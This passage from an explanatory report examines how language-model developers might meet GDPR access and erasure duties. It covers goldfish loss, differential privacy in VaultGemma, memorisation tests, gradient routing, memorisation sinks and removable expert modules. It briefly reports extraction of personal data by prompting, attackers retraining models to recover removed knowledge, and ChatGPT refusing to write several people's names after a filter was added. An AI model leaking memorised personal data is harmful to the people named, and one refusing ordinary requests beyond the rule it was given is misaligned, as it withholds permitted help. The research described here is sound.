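Here *m*_t is 0 for an ignored token and 1 for all others. The model is therefore not trained to predict the ignored tokens from that passage. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each of these tokens, and a wrong guess can make the rest of the text diverge from the original. The loss has to ignore the same tokens every time the passage occurs, or the model would eventually learn them all. The method therefore uses the tokens just before each token to calculate whether to ignore it.

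How well this protects a short fact depends on the share of tokens the loss ignores. Suppose each digit of Dora's ten-digit number is one token. If the loss ignores one token in four, the chance that the model trains on all ten digits is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. If it ignores one in fifty, the chance is about 82%. When only one digit is missing, an attacker has just ten numbers to try. If the number follows different words on different pages, the loss may ignore different digits on each page, and the model could then learn the whole number by combining them.

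The goldfish loss, like other measures against memorisation, may help a developer rely on legitimate interest, but it gives the developer no new way to answer a request from Dora.

### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of training. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the training data and *D′* the same data without one record. Training is differentially private if, for every set *T* of possible models,

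P(*A*(*D*) is in *T*) ≤ e^ε × P(*A*(*D′*) is in *T*) + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. Certified unlearning uses a similar formula, but differential privacy covers every record from the start, whether or not anyone asks for erasure. If a record means everything relating to one person, the formula limits how far apart the two models in the EDPB's with-and-without comparison can be.

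The usual method changes the ordinary training loop in two places, by clipping and by adding noise. At each step, the computer:

1. draws a random batch and calculates the slopes of the loss for each example separately;
2. clips each example's slopes, which means scaling them down if their combined length is above a limit *C*;
3. adds up the clipped slopes and adds random noise to each total;
4. divides by the size of the batch and moves the weights as usual.

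For an example with slopes *g*, clipping gives

clipped *g* = *g* × min(1, *C* / |*g*|)

When the company first adds Dora to its payroll data, her slopes have sizes 20 and 80, and their combined length is √(20² + 80²), or about 82. If the limit on that length is 10, clipping shrinks the slopes to 2.4 and 9.7. Google trained a language model called VaultGemma in this way, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.61 times the limit. Here that would be 6.1 for each of the two totals. With four employees, this noise hides much of Dora's influence, but it also hides much of what the other employees' data should contribute to the line. Private training therefore needs very large batches, in which the slopes that many examples share add up to far more than the noise. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 text sequences.

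### What VaultGemma guarantees

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. It has 1 billion weights and was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens as Gemma 2. Its privacy guarantee, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 760 words.

Since e² is about 7.4, training on one sequence can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely. If a model trained without the sequence had a 1% chance of stating some fact, a model trained with it could have up to a 7.4% chance. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the sequence was in the training data could become at most 88% sure. The guarantee is very strong for facts that are hard to guess. The chance of guessing a particular ten-digit number is one in ten billion, and training on one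 sequence could raise it to at most 8.5 in ten billion, including δ.

The guarantee weakens quickly if Dora's phone number appears in several sequences. For *k* sequences, *k*ε replaces ε, and δ grows to δ × (e^(*k*ε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1). The table applies these formulas to her number.

| Sequences with the number | Largest increase from ε | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 8.5 in 10 billion |
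| 5 | 22,000 times | 1 in 390,000 |
| 7 | 1.2 million times | 1 in 7,100 |
| 10 | 485 million times | 5.7% |
| 12 | 26 billion times | Practically no limit |

These figures are worst cases, and the real chance may be far lower. But Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in the Google blog post *VaultGemma* that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in one sequence, whereas it can generally provide one that occurs in many. Even a single web page can count as several sequences, because the training mixture could include a document up to seven times and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

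Sinha and McKenna would prefer to protect all of a user's data as a single record when it is clear which data belongs to which user. This is easy for a hospital with one file per patient, but a developer using web text would first have to work out which pages mention Dora.

#### Tests of memorisation

Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, and the model never produced the next 50, even approximately. Diwan, Wang and Alabi objected in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that most passages in such a sample probably occur only once, so models rarely memorise them anyway. They instead tested passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for a Gemma 2 model with about 2 billion weights.

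Google has not published its training data, so Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that these passages were in it. But when given the first half of a hash, a code that looks random, the model produced the second half. That would be practically impossible to guess, so the hash was almost certainly in the training data. The researchers also tried 200 prompts such as "You can reach Mark at phone number" and found real people's details in two of the answers. They do not treat this as proof of memorisation, because they could not check whether the details were in the training data.

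Neither test contradicts the guarantee, which is weakest for text that occurs many times. But both show that a developer can't use Google's finding of no memorisation as evidence that VaultGemma is anonymous for every data subject.

#### The cost in performance and accuracy

Google compared VaultGemma with a newer model of similar size, Gemma 3 1B, and with GPT-2 from 2019. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

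| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

The loss of factual knowledge creates a problem for the accuracy principle. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims in them. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Private models made up false facts rather than simply leaving out those they had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones.

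They also trained GPT-2 on made-up facts, such as the capitals of imaginary countries. Without noise, the model learned facts that occurred once in each pass through the data. With an ε of 30, it needed 60 occurrences per pass, and with an ε of 13 or less, it learned none even at that rate. This was a small experiment, and VaultGemma learned many common facts with an ε of 2, but Dora's year of birth is not a common fact. Private training may keep her true birth year out of the weights and leave the model more likely to invent one.

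#### What a developer could use it for

Google DeepMind advertises on its product page that *VaultGemma* "Helps ensure privacy compliance". Differential privacy could help a developer show that a model is anonymous, especially when each record belongs to one person. A hospital could use differential privacy when training an existing model further on medical reports, but this would not remove anything the model had already memorised from public text.

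Limiting the influence of training data does not help with later requests. Xu and colleagues point out that it is different from removing particular information on request. If Dora's number appears on twenty pages and VaultGemma states it correctly, Google would still need a way to erase the number.

### Confining a topic to chosen weights

Searching a finished model for the weights that hold one person's data rarely works well. Gradient routing avoids the search by deciding before training which weights will learn from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used this procedure:

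1. Add extra neurons to some layers.
2. During training, steer what the model learns from text on a chosen topic into the extra neurons.
3. After training, delete those neurons and briefly retrain the model on the remaining text to repair any damage.

They first removed stories about forests from a model with 28 million weights, and then tested the method on a model with 700 million.

The method can work even when the developer has labelled only part of the text on a topic. When Cloud and colleagues steered only the word "California" into one position in the model's internal states, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position. This is useful for a topic such as virology, where nobody can label every document. For a person it could cause harm, because neurons reserved for Dora might also absorb facts about her family or colleagues.

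Shilov and colleagues improved the method and used it to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights that they had trained on Wikipedia. Training needed about 6% more computation. To restore the knowledge, an attacker had to retrain the model on 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 13 million after a common unlearning method. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested models with up to 5 billion weights, the largest test of these designs. In a model with 800 million weights, they added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. Switching off a module gave results close to those of a model that had never trained on that subject. One training run replaced five and used about a fifth of the computation.

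These methods remove whole topics from a model, but Article 17 lets individuals request the erasure of their own data. If an authority found that a developer had collected medical forum posts unlawfully, the developer could use these methods to remove all of them. Handling individual requests this way would require a separate module for each of millions of people, which would make the model enormous.

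Such strict separation also causes problems when developers apply it to individual passages. When Ghosal and colleagues let repeated passages change only a reserved set of neurons, the rest of the model could not learn general lessons from them. The other neurons also came to depend on the reserved set, so deleting that set made the model worse at unrelated text.

### Memorisation sinks

Ghosal and colleagues proposed a less strict separation. They divide the neurons in each feed-forward network into a shared group, which is always active, and a pool of memorisation sinks. Each passage has an identifier that determines which sinks are active when the model trains on it, and all active neurons can learn from the passage. General patterns build up in the shared neurons because many texts reinforce them. Details specific to one passage tend to fade there as the model trains on other text, but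 they last longer in the sinks, which fewer texts change. After training, the developer removes the sinks.

In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, the method closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated passages and the loss on new text, so it reduces memorisation but may not eliminate it. General performance stayed close to that of ordinary training. The method still worked when up to 10% of the repeated passages had the wrong identifier, but did much worse at 50%. It removes all memorised passages together, so it doesn't help a developer find or erase Dora's data in particular.

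#### One set of neurons for each article

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) developed a successor to this method that makes the sinks individually removable. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article's title determined which 100 sinks it used. To unlearn an article, the developer stops activating its combination of sinks.

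One test used questions about facts in the articles. When an article's sinks were switched off, the model lost facts found only in that article but kept facts that also appeared elsewhere. The results were close to those of retraining without the article. Two common unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. Another test used one set of sinks for all the *Harry Potter* books. With those sinks off, recovering the books through further training was about as hard as teaching them to a model that had never trained on them. A common unlearning method failed the same test within ten training steps.

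This design could help with access as well as erasure. A developer could ask the model about Dora with the sinks for her page switched on and then off, a version of the EDPB's comparison that would take little computation. If her job title appeared only with the sinks on, it probably came from that page. Ghosal and colleagues suggest using the sinks to trace answers to their sources, but have not shown that this is reliable.

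The same property that preserves general knowledge makes a widely copied private fact hard to remove. If fifty pages give Dora's number, the shared neurons may learn it, and switching off the sinks for all fifty pages might not remove it. The developer also has to define the sources before training. Treating each web page as a source works well for a request about one page, but Dora may ask about a single sentence on a page that is mostly about other people. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle requests that do not match a source. They also have not tested whether the separation survives the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

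Switching off sinks leaves them in the file of weights, so anyone with the file could switch them on again. *GRIP* (2026) raises a similar objection to unlearning in models made of several expert networks, where some methods direct questions away from the expert that holds the information but do not erase the information. The developer could make the deletion permanent by setting the sinks to zero, but Ghosal and colleagues tested only switching them off. Each sink serves about 75,000 of the six million articles, and each permanent deletion would remove 1.25% of the pool, so half of the pool would be gone after about 55 deletions. A developer with many requests would therefore have to rely on switching sinks off, which is easier to defend as erasure if nobody outside the company has the weights.

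### Modules that a data owner can withdraw

Exact unlearning with SISA splits the data at random, so the shards don't correspond to anything outside the training procedure. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a language model whose training data is divided by owner instead. The model is a mixture of experts: its layers contain several networks, or experts, and only some of them process a given token. Each owner trains an expert on its own data without sharing it. The developer then combines these experts with one trained on public text, and can later leave out any owner's expert without further training. In tests with seven specialised datasets, adding the other experts to the public one improved performance by an average of 41%.

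This arrangement works well when a hospital withdraws from a project, because the developer can remove the hospital's expert and keep the rest. If one patient asks for erasure, the hospital has to retrain only its own expert, which takes far less computation than retraining the whole model. The design doesn't help people whose data is in the public text, because all of that text is in one expert.

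*Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) proves that deleting a module can exactly remove the effect of the data that trained it, but warns that the proof does not cover anything the starting model already held. Separation may also need explicit controls during training, since in *Pristine Models* (2026) unsafe knowledge spread beyond its removable branch without them.

Developers would like to apply such designs to models they have already trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that moves dangerous knowledge from an existing model into removable experts. The full method scored 64.3% on a measure of the knowledge left in the original weights, compared with 68.4% for the simpler approach of masking slopes. Most of the measured knowledge therefore stayed in the original weights, so the method cannot yet repair existing models.

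### Facts in an external store

A developer can also keep facts about people in a database instead of in the weights. When someone asks about Dora, the software adds her record to the prompt, much as ChatGPT now uses pages from a web search. The developer can find, copy, correct or delete the record, as with the payroll table. This is the only one of these designs that directly supports the rights of access, rectification and erasure. If several companies' models use the same database, one correction can also reach all of them, whereas correcting one copy of a model's weights leaves the other copies unchanged.

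*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) applies a related idea to image recognition. The model has an attached memory, and the developer makes it forget an example by deleting that example's key, without retraining.

Keeping the same facts out of the weights is difficult, because a language model needs a large amount of text to learn to write and reason, and web text contains information about many people. Deleting Dora's record from the external store will not help if the model has memorised a copy from a web page. The store therefore works best together with filtering, deduplication or differential privacy. The developer would also have to delete any copies of the record in caches and saved conversations.

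### Incentives for developers

European guidance already gives developers reasons to adopt some of these methods. In its draft, the EDPB counts deduplication, opt-out lists and an up-to-date public list of scraped websites in a developer's favour. It also recommends recording when the developer scraped each page, and considers it good practice to publish the page addresses in a searchable form. A developer that did this would have much of the index it needs to answer access requests, and could use the same index to assign sinks to pages.

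These incentives come from a draft, and we can mostly only predict how developers will respond to them. Developers' use of filters is better documented. OpenAI offered to block Max Schrems's name when he asked for a correction, and ChatGPT later refused to write several other people's names. The draft's duty to filter sensitive data may strengthen developers' preference for filters.

#### More identifying data, or less

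Protecting people individually can require a developer to know more about them. An opt-out list must include details that identify each person on the relevant websites. To protect everything about Dora as one record, or to give her a removable set of neurons, the developer would have to link her staff page, her forum posts and the news stories that mention her. Doing this for everyone in the training data would create a directory that could be more dangerous than the scattered pages.

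Article 11 creates the opposite incentive, because a developer might delete its index and then tell people who make requests that it cannot find them. There is no evidence yet that data-protection law has pushed developers in either direction.

#### Less disclosure of training data

Publishing training data makes it easier for outsiders to prove memorisation. Researchers could check the outputs of the OLMo models against their public training data, but Diwan and colleagues could not do this for VaultGemma. A company worried about complaints therefore has a reason to publish less. But companies also keep training data secret because of competition and copyright claims, so secrecy alone does not show that data-protection law has had an effect. The EDPB's proposed lists of sources would only partly help, because a list of websites does not show which text the developer used.

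Legal disputes may already have affected how companies describe their models. In a footnote to its *VaultGemma* report, Google denies implying that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy. Google gives no reason, but the courts in Munich and London had to decide whether weights contain copies.

#### Reluctance to improve

In its draft, the EDPB expects developers to keep up with better techniques, so a company that proved a separable design worked in a large chatbot might create a new obligation for itself and its competitors. That could discourage companies from testing such designs or publishing the results. So far, there is some evidence against this prediction. Google released VaultGemma's weights and training method, and Anthropic researchers helped develop the later versions of gradient routing.

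### Whether researchers cite the law

Some researchers who work on separating or removing knowledge cite legal demands. Ghosal and colleagues begin their 2026 paper by noting that developers may have to remove personal or copyrighted data to meet legal requirements, and cite a study of the GDPR and language models. *GRIP* names the GDPR as a motive in its ethics statement, and *Models Designed to Forget* refers to individual privacy and consent. These statements don't show whether the researchers would have done the work without the law.

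Research on gradient routing has mainly been motivated by safety rather than data protection. Cloud and colleagues wanted to make AI systems easier to control, while Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues wanted to keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, from people who might misuse it. A developer could use the same kind of module to keep a hospital's records separate. But removing a virology module can be useful even if some harmless biology is lost with it, whereas an erasure request requires the developer to remove one person's data and leave everyone else's in place.
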